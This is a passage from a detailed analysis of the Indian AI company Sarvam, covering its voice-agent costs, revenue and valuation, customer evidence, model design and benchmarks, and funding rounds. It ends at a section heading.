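Interruptions are also hard to handle. People on Indian phone lines say "haan" or "achha" to show that they are listening, so an agent that stops whenever it detects speech will keep breaking off. Developers can make it wait for three words before it stops, but then it will talk over someone who says only "wait". A lender will care about this because it is paying for completed repayments, and a borrower who finds the call annoying can hang up.

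### What a five-minute call costs

The published prices are enough for an estimate if we assume that the agent talks for half the call at about 900 characters a minute, and that there are 15 exchanges. The model has to reread its instructions and the conversation at each exchange, so we also assume that it reads 3,000 tokens each time on average.

| Part of the call | Assumed use | List price | Cost |
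|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 5 minutes of audio | ₹0.49 a minute | ₹2.45 |
| Language model | 45,000 tokens read, 1,000 written | ₹10 and ₹25 per million | ₹0.48 |
| Speech synthesis | 2,250 characters | ₹2 per 1,000 | ₹4.50 |
| Total | | | ₹7.43 |

That is about 8 US cents before tax. The finished product costs at least ₹15 (16 cents) for the same five minutes and includes the phone connection, testing tools and analytics. The language model, which Sarvam trained from scratch at great expense, accounts for about 6% of the cost of the parts. Most of the cost is for the models that let the agent hear and speak, which are also Sarvam's.

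Low wages limit how much more Sarvam can charge. If a call-centre worker in India costs an employer ₹25,000 a month and spends 5,000 minutes of it on calls (both reasonable guesses), a five-minute call costs ₹25. Using an AI agent at ₹15 for the same call saves money, but the saving is modest after paying to connect the call and keeping some staff for difficult ones. The case is much better for calls that nobody would otherwise make, such as reminding tens of millions of insurance customers about a renewal in the same month, because no insurer would hire enough people to do that.

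Sarvam has raised some of its prices. An older price list shows its fast speech-synthesis model at ₹1 per 1,000 characters, half the present price. Another earlier list, Sarvam AI's *API pricing*, shows its two main language models as free. Sarvam has also cut the price of reading a page from ₹1.50 to ₹0.50, and The Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI slashes Vision API pricing by 67%* reports that the company attributed the cut to a more efficient system. Charging for models that used to be free is a fair test of whether people want them, but Sarvam has not published how many developers stayed.

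### Engineers who come with the product

Forward-deployed engineers connect Voice Agents to a lender's loan records and help decide what the agent may promise. Dhruvaraj writes in the New Indian Express that Sarvam's strategy is to make localisation and deployment part of the product.

This helps to win contracts because buyers usually worry most that the project will fail, and here the supplier's own staff share the job of making it succeed. Even a bank with no AI specialists can buy. Sarvam benefits too, because its engineers run into problems in real calls that they would not have thought of in a laboratory. For a while, working with these engineers was the only way to get Voice Agents. Sarvam AI's *Announcing Voice Agents* explains that the engineers first deployed the product at large enterprises, where they dealt with bad phone lines and callers who switched languages mid-sentence,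 and that the company later turned what they had built into something anyone could sign up for.

The drawback is engineers' wages. Suppose an engineer costs Sarvam ₹4 million a year, and half of the ₹3 a minute it charges goes on running the calls. A customer would then have to make nearly 1,500 five-minute calls every day of the year to cover the engineer's cost. A big insurer can easily do this, but a regional lender making a few hundred calls a day would have to pay a separate fee for the engineer's time.

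Self-service is a sensible answer for smaller customers. Sarvam promised deployment in under 24 hours on its earlier product page, *Conversational AI Agents Built for India*, and now promises less than five minutes on *Voice agents that sound human and deliver results*. But the agent a customer gets in five minutes can talk and isn't connected to a core banking system. Sarvam also still offers the option of passing difficult callers to a human only to enterprise customers, who are the most likely to need engineers.

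Sarvam's low margins could improve. Palantir, the American software company that made forward-deployed engineering famous, lost money for most of its first two decades and then became very profitable, partly because it could reuse its engineers' earlier work for new customers. Sarvam could also benefit from reuse if the tenth lender needs much less work than the first. But Palantir had patient investors, and customers such as American intelligence agencies that paid far more than ₹3 a minute.

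### Revenue and the valuation

The best evidence on whether customers will pay is Sarvam's revenue, which *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI* (2026) gives for three years. The rules of SEBI, India's securities regulator, required HCLTech, Sarvam's largest recent investor, to file the disclosure with the country's stock exchanges when it invested.

| Financial year | Revenue |
|---|---|
| FY24 | Nil |
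| FY25 | ₹1.5 crore |
| FY26 (unaudited) | ₹45.1 crore |

Sarvam was incorporated on 14 July 2023, so FY24 covered only its first eight and a half months. Revenue grew thirtyfold between FY25 and FY26, but the FY25 figure was only ₹1.5 crore (about $160,000), which one decent contract could have brought in. The FY26 figure, about $4.8 million, is more useful because it is too large to come from a handful of trials. An auditor could still change it, for instance by moving income from a long contract into a later year.

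At $1.5 billion, investors valued Sarvam at a little over 300 times its FY26 revenue. The price HCLTech paid for its 10.46% stake implies nearly the same multiple. The valuation includes the new cash, and subtracting the $234 million Sarvam had raised by then lowers the multiple to about 265, which is still very high. If investors one day value the company at a more ordinary 20 times revenue, it will need annual sales of $75 million to keep its June valuation. That is 16 times its FY26 revenue, equivalent to quadrupling sales two years running. A company that has just grown thirtyfold might well manage it, but further sales will be harder to win than the first ones were.

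These investors were paying for what Sarvam might become, and HCLTech also invested because it wants to build products for its clients on Sarvam's models. So the valuation is poor evidence that customers will pay.

HCLTech's disclosure doesn't include Sarvam's profit or loss. A company that trains large models on revenue of this size is almost certainly losing money. Sarvam could plausibly grow into a sustainable business on Indian sales alone if it spends ₹100 crore a year, but probably not if it spends ₹1,000 crore. Business Today made sustainability half of its test, and outsiders can't judge that half without knowing the size of the loss. The disclosure also doesn't split revenue between government and private customers, or between recurring contracts and one-off projects.

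### What the usage figures leave open

When it announced the funding, Sarvam also published several usage figures, which HCLTech included in its own version of the release. The table shows what each would be worth at list prices, calculated from simple assumptions. Sarvam has not reported any of these amounts as income.

| Sarvam's claim, June 2026 | Value at list price | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
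| 2 million interactions a day | ₹219 crore a year, if each is a one-minute call | Whether an interaction is a whole call or a single message |
| 10 million API calls a day | Impossible to work out, as prices differ by model | How many used free models or free credit |
| Data from 17 million farmers | ₹5.1 crore, at one minute each | What the agriculture ministry paid, if anything |
| Renewal campaign for 45 million policyholders | ₹13.5 crore, at one minute each | How many people answered, and how many renewed |
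| 500,000 hours of audio transcribed a month | ₹17.6 crore a year | How much of it came from Sarvam's own voice agents, which would count it twice |

Calls worth ₹219 crore a year would be almost five times Sarvam's entire FY26 revenue. The two figures are compatible because Sarvam said that use had doubled in the two months before June, after most of FY26 was over. Large customers presumably also pay less than ₹3 a minute. If the 2 million interactions were mostly paid calls at about the list price, FY27 revenue should pass ₹200 crore. Revenue of ₹80 crore would mean that most of them were very short, very cheap or free.

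Another problem is that the farmer and policyholder campaigns were temporary, so the revenue from them may not recur. At list prices and one minute per person, the two would have brought in ₹18.6 crore, about two-fifths of FY26 revenue. Sarvam has not published their dates or prices, so they may have earned far less, or earned part of it in another year. Still, a company with a few very large campaigns can have a very good year followed by a bad one. An insurer that renews policies annually has a good reason to come back, but a ministry that has finished a survey may not need another for years.

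API calls are the weakest evidence of payment. Sarvam gave away its main language models for part of its history, and it still gives every new user ₹100 of credit. Calls also vary in size, since sending a single sentence for translation counts as one call and so does sending an hour of audio. Still, the number of calls tripled in three months, which suggests that developers find the models useful enough to build with, and some of them will end up paying.

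The November figure of more than 100 enterprises and government institutions "building on" Sarvam's technology could include anything from a ministry that depends on it every day to a bank with two engineers testing the speech model. If 100 customers had contributed equally to FY26 revenue, each would have paid about ₹4.5 million ($48,000), the price of a serious trial or a small working system. It is more likely that a few customers paid much more and many paid very little.

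NVIDIA, whose chips Sarvam uses, is even less careful with such numbers. *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*, its promotional account, puts Sarvam's reach at 1.4 billion Indians. At 2 million interactions a day, Sarvam would need nearly two years to interact with each of them once.

### Eda's four tests

The four tests that Eda set for large Indian companies in ThePrint ask for better evidence than endorsements:

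- **Production.** The company uses Sarvam with real customers, and would suffer if it failed. Trials don't count.
- **Budget.** It has set aside money for Sarvam in particular, apart from its general spending on AI.
- **An owner.** One named senior executive has the job of making Sarvam work there. Eda thinks a committee would let the project die quietly.
- **A timetable.** The company has promised in public how much it will run on Indian AI, and by when.

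HCLTech's disclosure lists five Indian businesses as Sarvam's partners: the state-owned life insurer LIC, the large insurer SBI Life, the bank IDFC, the Tata group's lender Tata Capital, and the payments app CRED.

Tata Capital does best on these tests. Its chief digital officer, Shallu Kaushik, says on Sarvam AI's home page that the lender has built conversations in several languages into its consumer loan products, and that this is cost-effective. NVIDIA also names Tata Capital as a client that uses Sarvam's agents to automate sales, customer support and identity checks. Tata Capital very probably passes the production test. Testimonials and suppliers' pages are both advertising, but an executive at a regulated lender would be unwise to claim a working system that did not exist. Tata Capital also partly meets the third test, because Kaushik is a named senior person. It is unclear whether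 Kaushik's career depends on the result, as Eda wants, and there is no published budget or timetable.

There is less evidence on LIC and SBI Life. "Partner" can mean a paying customer, a company running a trial, or one that has signed an agreement to talk further. The campaign for 45 million policyholders was certainly production work, but Sarvam identified the client only as one of India's leading insurance providers, so the campaign cannot be attributed to either company. There is no public evidence on the other three tests for either insurer.

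Eda asked in a headline why Infosys was not using Sarvam yet, but NVIDIA lists Infosys as a client, along with Tata Capital. Either Infosys signed up later or Eda missed a smaller arrangement. NVIDIA also says that the authority behind Aadhaar uses Sarvam to collect spoken feedback and send fraud alerts, which would be production use by almost any standard. In October, Sarvam announced a "joint framework" with the headquarters that coordinates India's army, navy and air force, but such frameworks do not always lead to contracts.

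The missing budgets and timetables should not count heavily against Sarvam. Companies rarely publish what they spend with one software supplier, and a bank that announced a deadline for moving to Sarvam would give up its bargaining power. Eda designed these tests to shame companies into a commitment, and they do that better than they measure sales. Production is the test most directly related to payment. Renewal would be a useful fifth test, because a customer that signs a second contract has seen what the first one delivered.

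### The groups that chose American suppliers

Tata and Reliance have made large commitments to OpenAI and Meta. Eda describes Tata's deployment of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, as one of the biggest in the world, and notes that Reliance has a $100 million joint venture with Meta built on Meta's Llama models. The venture alone is worth about 20 times what Sarvam earned in FY26, although it is an investment rather than a purchase.

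Eda accepts that these were probably good decisions for the companies that made them. They also leave more room for Sarvam than the headline sums suggest. Tata, for example, chose ChatGPT for office staff and Sarvam for borrowers who would rather speak Tamil or Gujarati. An employee in Mumbai writing a report in English has little use for Sarvam's main strength. But office work may be the better business, because companies pay for AI per employee every month, while a collections call brings in ₹15.

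HCLTech, Sarvam's lead investor, also has a partnership with Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Under it, HCLTech is to set up a dedicated Anthropic business unit and build Claude into some of its own software. It would be odd for an IT-services company to offer its clients only one supplier, but the partnership means that even inside HCLTech, Sarvam will have to win each piece of work against one of the strongest models available.

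### Krutrim's change of business

Another Indian AI company, Krutrim, found customers by shifting to cloud services. Founded by Bhavish Aggarwal of the ride-hailing company Ola, it became India's first AI "unicorn", a start-up worth at least $1 billion, while it was developing its own language models and planning its own chips. Late in 2025 it paused the chip work and put its money and staff into renting out computing power and the software to run AI on it. Rediff's *Krutrim's Strategic Pivot* (2026) reports that in FY26 the company's revenue tripled to about ₹300 crore and it made its first annual profit, with an after-tax margin of over 10%.

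Krutrim earned more than six times as much as Sarvam in the same year, and kept at least ₹30 crore of it. This suggests that Indian businesses will pay for computing more readily than for Indian models. Companies already have budgets for cloud services and know how to compare offers. A voice agent needs a new budget, and the money often has to come from a call centre whose manager would prefer to keep it.

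Krutrim's example may make the cloud business look better than it is, however. Aggarwal also founded the scooter maker Ola Electric, and Krutrim lists mobility first among the sectors it serves. If much of the ₹300 crore came from Aggarwal's other companies, it would show that a founder can move work to his own supplier, which doesn't help Sarvam. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can also sustain price cuts on rented computing for longer than any Indian start-up.

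Sarvam already has a small business of this kind in Token Factory. A commercial president might want more of it because a customer who switches from Sarvam's own 105B model to a larger one, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, adds much more to revenue. Sarvam's list price for a million output tokens is ₹950 for Kimi and ₹25 for the 105B model. Kimi also costs more to run, so the profit may be no better.

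## Whether the models are good enough and cheap enough

Sarvam's 105B model is so much cheaper than Kimi K3.1 Pro that it is the obvious choice of the two for any job it can do well. OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA also publish open-weight models, smaller than Kimi, that a bank could run on its own machines, and some of them are good at Indian languages. Sarvam's models have to beat those on quality or cost to justify what Sarvam spends on training.

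### How Sarvam trained its models

Sarvam announced its two main text models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, in February 2026. The names give each model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Both started from random parameters, whereas Sarvam's previous model, Sarvam M, was adapted from a Mistral model, as Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) points out. Sarvam still used American software to pre-train the new models, NVIDIA's NeMo and Megatron-LM.

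Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes three stages of training.

1. **Pre-training.** The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The 30B model read 16 trillion tokens and the 105B model 12 trillion, made up of code, web pages, mathematics, specialist material and text in many languages. Some of it was synthetic, meaning that software had generated it.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns from good answers to difficult prompts, including records of agents using tools.
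3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts problems and earns rewards for correct answers, for code that runs and for following instructions.

Sarvam's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, handles all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. But much of the multilingual training text was in the ten most widely spoken, and Sarvam AI's developer documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, lists only those ten and English. A state government that needs Santali or Bodo should test the model before signing a contract.

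### Active parameters

Both models are mixtures of experts. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every parameter helps process every token. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The 105B model has 128 experts in each such layer and uses eight at a time, plus one that handles every token, according to Sarvam AI's model card, *sarvam-105b-fp8* (a model card is the technical description that comes with the weights). The parameters that process a given token are called its active parameters.

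The card gives these as 10.3 billion. At the launch, Sarvam gave lower figures of 9 billion for the 105B model and 1 billion for the 30B model, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026). Sarvam now gives 2.4 billion for the 30B model. The card includes most of the 105B model's dimensions, and the model directory ApX lists its layer and attention head counts, so the 10.3 billion figure can be checked.

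- Each expert has three matrices of 4,096 by 2,048 numbers, or about 25.2 million parameters. Nine experts in each of 31 layers make 7.02 billion.
- Attention, the part of each layer that relates a token to earlier ones, adds 3.03 billion.
- One layer without experts, which the 30B model also has, adds 0.20 billion.

The sum is 10.25 billion, so the card's figure is right to within rounding. Counting every expert and the parameters that store the vocabulary gives a total of 106 billion.

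### What a token costs to process

A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Sarvam's 105B model uses roughly 10 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs about 21 billion operations, roughly a tenth of the 210 billion that a dense model of the same size would need.

Using only some of the experts for each token doesn't reduce the memory the model needs. The next token may need any of the experts, so all 105 billion parameters must stay loaded. Developers can reduce the memory the parameters take up by storing each number less precisely.

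| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 210 GB | Three or more 80 GB chips |
| 8 | About 105 GB | Two chips, in the model card's instructions |
| 4 | 65 GB | One 96 GB card |

The four-bit version came out in November. *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, by Kanchwala, gives its size, which exceeds 53 GB presumably because some of the model stays at higher precision. This version makes private use much easier, because a company can buy a single workstation card instead of a server.

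Running the language model on a dedicated chip saves money only if the chip is busy enough. Suppose a suitable chip rents for ₹190 (about $2) an hour. At Sarvam's list prices, the language model's share of a five-minute voice call is ₹0.48, so the rent equals the price of about 400 calls an hour, or 33 at any one time. A lender with fewer simultaneous calls would do better to buy tokens from Sarvam. An insurer with hundreds would do better to rent chips, since 33 calls need only about a tenth of the peak computing capacity of an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip. But neither company would save much, because the language model is such a small part of a call's cost.

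The list prices are also temporary. Sarvam's documentation describes them as introductory pricing, which runs to the end of 2026.

### Tokens per word

Sarvam charges by the token, so the cost of processing a given text depends as much on the number of tokens per word as on the price per token.

A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary of pieces, usually learned from sample text. If the sample was mostly English, the vocabulary will include whole English words but only fragments of Marathi. Indian scripts add another difficulty. Computers store many of their vowels as separate marks attached to a consonant, and a tokeniser that splits at those marks cuts words into very small pieces. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) explains this problem for Tamil and reports that the tokeniser of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, needed 9.44 tokens for a Tamil word and 1.35 for an English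 one. The paper's own tokeniser, built for Tamil, needed 1.55 for a Tamil word.

A borrower might ask in Marathi, "पुढचा हप्ता कधी आहे?" ("When is the next instalment?"). The table shows how two simplified tokenisers would split this question. The first has only single characters in its vocabulary, and the second has all four words.

| Vocabulary | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | प · ु · ढ · च · ा · ह · प · ् · त · ा · क · ध · ी · आ · ह · े · ? | 17 |
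| Whole words | पुढचा · हप्ता · कधी · आहे · ? | 5 |

At the same price per token, the first split costs 3.4 times as much as the second. It also fills the model's memory of the conversation 3.4 times as fast.

Real tokenisers mostly fall between these two. Wizwand's *Tokenization Efficiency on IN22-Gen (test)* compares several on the same text in Indian scripts. Multiplying tokens per word by operations per token gives the number of operations each model needs per word. The active parameter counts for the last two models come from their developers. Both Sarvam models use the same tokeniser.

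| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per word | Operations per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 2.4 billion | 2.35 | 11 billion |
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion | 2.35 | 48 billion |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 3.37 | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 5.43 | 402 billion |

Sarvam has a large advantage over DeepSeek-R1, an older Chinese model, partly because of its tokeniser and partly because its model is smaller. OpenAI's model is a harder competitor. It splits Indian words into 43% more tokens than Sarvam's, but it activates half as many parameters per token, so it needs about 30% less arithmetic per word than Sarvam's 105B model. Sarvam can undercut OpenAI's model on price, but the 105B model's design doesn't make it cheaper to run.

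Tokenisation does help justify training from scratch. Sarvam M inherited Mistral's tokeniser, which had no tokens for the Odia script, according to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*. Sarvam M needed 5.21 tokens per word in Wizwand's comparison, more than twice as many as Sarvam's current models. A company can fit a new tokeniser to someone else's model, but it then has to retrain part of that model.

Competitors can copy this advantage, and some already have. Soket AI, another Indian laboratory with support from the IndiaAI Mission, reports in its *EKA-1 Technical Report* that its model's tokeniser uses 5% fewer tokens than Sarvam's on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. The tokeniser in *indictok-256k*, by an individual developer, vivekvar, also beat Sarvam's, averaging 2.12 tokens per word against 2.45 across all 22 languages. Even with Sarvam's tokeniser, the same sentences cost 1.83 times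 as much in Indian languages as in English.

### General ability

On Sarvam's own figures, the 105B model was competitive with others of its size. It beat GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with almost the same number of parameters, on 13 of 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The exception was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. The 105B model fixed 45.0% of them, and GLM-4.5-Air fixed 57.6%.

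Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, got a different result in April. Its Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score.

| Open-weight model of about 100 billion parameters | Score, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 |

The 30B model scored 12, while comparable models scored between 17 and 30. The 105B model came last against its four rivals. Artificial Analysis says all four activate more parameters per token, which would partly explain the result, but gpt-oss-120b, which came first, activates half as many as the 105B model.

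The two sets of results differ mainly because they measure different things. Sarvam's table includes many mathematics and exam-style tests, some of which no longer separate good models from one another. On Math500, for example, all four models in the table scored between 97.0% and 98.6%. Artificial Analysis included a harder test of working in a computer terminal, on which the 105B model scored 1.5% and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%. It also included a test of factual knowledge that deducts marks for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Sarvam's models did badly on that test, with −60 for the 105B, because they tended to give wrong answers rather than decline.

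Guessing is a serious fault in a system that talks to the public. It is less dangerous in a collections call, where the due date comes from the lender's records, than on a government helpline that has to explain who qualifies for a subsidy. The 105B model did better on agentic tasks, scoring 25 on Artificial Analysis' measure, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air at 21 and INTELLECT-3 at 20.

Sarvam has since replaced that model with Sarvam-105B-1711, a new version of the same size released on 22 November, which its voice agents and Indus Cowork already use. The new version averages 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, up from 42.6 for the February one, according to a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. On the same tests, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 66.3, as Kanchwala reports. These results come from Sarvam's own testing. Flash-Lite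 is in Google's cheapest class of model, but that is the right class to compare with for a product that charges ₹3 a minute, and a model that equals Flash-Lite is good enough for most phone calls. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* has no score for the 105B model on the current version of its index, so the independent results are for a model that Sarvam no longer serves.

Press accounts of the price mixed up two figures. Sarvam charges ₹25 (about $0.27) per million output tokens, not the $0.15 in the post that Kanchwala cites. The $0.15 is a blended price, which *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) gives as ₹13.75 and which corresponds to three input tokens for every output token. Gemini's $0.85 is presumably also a blended price, and if so, Sarvam's model costs less than a fifth as much. It might still cost less after the introductory period, since Sarvam could double its prices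 and remain well below Google's.

### Indian languages

Sarvam's strongest claim is about Indian languages. It says the February 105B model won 90% of comparisons with other models, and the 30B model 89%. Sarvam wrote 110 prompts in English, 50 for general conversation and the rest on science, mathematics and coding. It translated them into 22 languages, in both the native script and the Latin letters that many Indians use when they text. It used Google's Gemini 3 to compare pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length, with English answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as a reference for usefulness.

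The test's use of Latin letters is a strength because most benchmarks ignore them. Sarvam also published the prompts, so anyone can repeat the test. But the 90% win rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a model can win by writing fluent Marathi when its rival switches to Hindi, even if both get the facts wrong. Translated prompts also leave out much of what an Indian user would ask, such as how to correct a name on a ration card.

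Soket AI's tests of the 30B model depended more on correct answers. MILU consists of multiple-choice questions in Indian languages, many from Indian exams, and comes from AI4Bharat, the laboratory Kumar co-founded. XQuAD-IN consists of questions about a passage given to the model.

| Model | MILU (%) | XQuAD-IN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer | 72.6 | 90.2 |
| Google's Gemma 4 26B | 69.6 | 89.7 |
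| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.4 | 80.2 |
| Soket's EKA-1 | 49.9 | 86.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.3 | 86.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 48.5 | 84.6 |
| Sarvam 30B | 48.3 | 62.6 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano | 45.0 | 64.2 |

Soket competes with Sarvam and had a reason to make Sarvam look bad, but it ranked its own model only fourth on each test. The result weakens the case for national models, because an open-weight model from Google answered far more questions correctly in Indian languages than one an Indian company had trained for the purpose. Soket's settings may have suited Sarvam's model poorly, particularly for reading comprehension, where a score of 62.6 seems low for a model of this quality.

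Sarvam's own later results also suggest that the February models had weaknesses. On its new measure of Indian-language ability, the February 105B model scores 30.1 and the November version 79.1. The new measure must be much harder than the old one, on which the February model won nine comparisons in ten. A gain of 49 points in nine months is impressive, and if it carries over to tests like Soket's, the November model could catch up with Gemma. Nobody outside Sarvam has published such a comparison.

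### Speech and document reading

The published evidence is weakest for the speech models, which make up most of the cost of a voice call. *India’s Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), reports that Sarvam Vision, a document-reading model, and Bulbul V3, a text-to-speech model, outperform Gemini and ChatGPT on benchmarks relevant to India. It presents these results as Sarvam's achievements and describes no test of its own.

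The claim is plausible, because speech in a dozen Indian languages is a narrow field where a specialist with good recordings can beat a much larger company. Buyers can also check it cheaply. At list prices, a bank could have Sarvam transcribe 100 hours of its own calls for ₹2,940 and read 1,000 of its own forms for ₹500. It could send the same material to Google and have its staff count each company's mistakes. That would be better evidence for the bank than any benchmark, because the test would include calls made over its own bad phone lines.

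### The decision model

Sarvam Prism, launched in early November, is a narrower model built for decision-making. It responds in 44 milliseconds, and enterprises can adapt it and run it on their own infrastructure, according to webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026). Sarvam built it on the 105B model and released the weights under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use.

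Large models often take 5 to 20 milliseconds to write each token, so 44 milliseconds allows for a few words at most. That is enough to choose from a list, such as whether a complaint goes to the fraud team or whether a caller has agreed to pay. A voice agent could make such a choice without a noticeable pause. Older classifiers are even faster, but each needs thousands of examples of its task. A model built on the 105B can probably follow a rule that a manager writes in plain English and apply it to a message that mixes Hindi and English.

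Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time* reports a benchmark score of 71.8 for the model. If that is the percentage of correct decisions, more than a quarter were wrong. A lender could accept that error rate for sorting emails, but not for refusing loans. Open weights help because a lender can train the model further on its own past decisions while keeping those records in-house.

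### Models a customer could run instead

A customer who wants to run a model privately has many to choose from, and they have improved quickly since February. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the strongest open-weight models and would be the better option for difficult coding or research. It is also much larger, so a private copy needs a server with many chips, while Sarvam's compressed 105B needs only one card. A company that mainly wants to answer phone calls would leave most of that server's capacity unused.

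NVIDIA is a more direct competitor, even though Sarvam buys its chips. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used Google's Gemma 4 to translate English documents into Indian languages, then combined the translations with natural text for a further stage of pre-training. This produced about 2.5 trillion tokens in twelve languages, including 225 billion in Latin letters, and another 327 billion in ten languages with less text online. The larger pool alone is a fifth the size of the 105B model's pre-training data. Translated documents teach a model more about how a language works than about India, since a page about American mortgages has the same subject in Tamil. But NVIDIA's work shows that a foreign company can quickly fill much of the gap that Sarvam set out to fill.

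The smaller model in that family, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and can take in up to 1 million tokens at once (LMSYS, 2026). Sarvam 30B is almost the same size but can take in only 65,000 tokens. NVIDIA can afford to give such models away because they encourage people to buy its chips, while Sarvam has no comparable business to pay for its research.

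Speed also affects cost. Sarvam reports that its 30B model, running on Sarvam's own optimised software, produced three to six times as many tokens per chip as a Qwen3 model on an H100. Soket ran Sarvam's 30B model on standard software and found that its own EKA-1 was at least three times as fast with 100 simultaneous requests and very long answers. Sarvam's main product handles phone calls, which involve short answers, so Soket's result matters less for it than for agents that write code or work through long problems.

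The 105B model compares best with these alternatives when a buyer wants the whole system, because the voice agents already use it, one company is responsible for all the parts, and the price is low. For a buyer who only needs an open-weight language model, it is one of several good options, and Gemma 4 may be better.

### The July announcements and the trillion-parameter model

On 30 July Sarvam launched Epoch Builder Edition, a platform on which organisations can build and adapt their own models. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) reports that the platform includes models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, which Sarvam trained on 2 trillion tokens in more than ten Indian languages. The private preview was due in August and general availability in late 2026. Two trillion tokens is a sixth of what Sarvam used to train its 105B model, so the new models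 are probably starting points for customers to train further on their own data. If the 70B model is dense, it will need nearly seven times as much arithmetic per token as the 105B model. A bank might pay for that extra computation to get a model it can adapt, but probably not to answer routine calls.

Sarvam's most ambitious project is a model with more than a trillion parameters. In May it reportedly gave itself nine months to train one, which would mean finishing by February 2027. In July it said it would build the model from scratch in India and price it five times below global rivals, according to Kanchwala in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. In mid-November the company still said the launch was coming soon, and its documentation still lists the 105B as its flagship. The models Kumar promised on 22 November for the following two weeks were for vision,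 speech and small devices.

The cost of running the trillion-parameter model will depend on how many of its parameters are active for each token. If Sarvam keeps activating about a tenth of them, each token will need around 200 billion operations, ten times as many as now. Activating 3% would cut that to about 60 billion, and developers of other very large models have made similar choices. Sarvam has less scope to reduce memory use. At the same compression as the 105B model, a trillion parameters would take up about 620 GB, which would require seven 96 GB cards even before allowing space for the conversation.

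The price promise is harder to assess because "global rivals" is vague. A fifth of Sarvam's price for Kimi's output would be ₹190 per million tokens, nearly eight times the price of the 105B. Coding and cybersecurity customers would compare a Sarvam model at that price with Kimi on results. The tokeniser would matter little to them, because most code is in English letters regardless of who writes it.

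## Whether the money and computing power suffice

Sarvam had raised about $350 million by August 2026, which would easily pay for another model the size of its 105-billion-parameter one. The trillion-parameter model is a much bigger project, and the same money has to cover salaries, engineers at customers' offices and the chips used to answer calls.

### The funding rounds

In 2023 Sarvam raised about $41 million from Lightspeed, Peak XV and Khosla Ventures. AI Tech Connect gives that figure for Sarvam's seed round and Series A combined.

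In June 2026 Sarvam announced a first close of $234 million on a planned $300 million Series B, keeping the round open for the rest. HCLTech, the largest investor, paid ₹1,427.25 crore ($150 million) in cash for 41,421 shares, or 10.46% of the company, according to its *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosures Requirements)* (2026). Bessemer Venture Partners also invested, and existing investors Khosla and Peak XV put in more.

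A $75 million extension followed in August. Sarvam issued 20,251 new shares at ₹344,570 each, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor In $75 Million Series B*. NVIDIA paid about ₹238 crore ($25 million) for a 1.66% stake, and the investment firm Glade Brook Capital paid about ₹190 crore for 1.33%. Smaller funds, angel investors and family offices bought the rest.

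HCLTech had paid almost exactly the same price per share in June. So the August money was the rest of the June round, and NVIDIA's investment did not raise the price. HCLTech's $150 million for 10.46% implies that Sarvam was worth $1.43 billion. Adding the $66 million that Sarvam still had to raise gives $1.5 billion, so the post-money valuation announced in June probably assumed that Sarvam would raise the whole $300 million.

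The extension reduced HCLTech's stake to 9.95%. The founders together still hold just over 38%, which is less than a majority, although Kanchwala describes it as one. It is probably enough to block the biggest decisions, because Indian company law requires three-quarters of the votes for a special resolution.

The data company Tracxn counts two rounds in 2026, of $255 million and $90 million, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). Its total of $345 million is higher than the $309 million in the announcements. Exchange rates cannot explain the gap, since Tracxn's figure is 9% higher for the first round and 20% higher for the second. Tracxn may have included shares that Sarvam sold after each announcement. The estimates below use $309 million because it fits the published share prices and stakes.

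Tracxn also links the funding to the American order of 12 June against Anthropic's models. But Sarvam announced its first close three days after the order, which is too little time to negotiate a $150 million investment. The order could have helped Sarvam raise the August money, although it did not get the company a better price.

### What the investors gain besides shares

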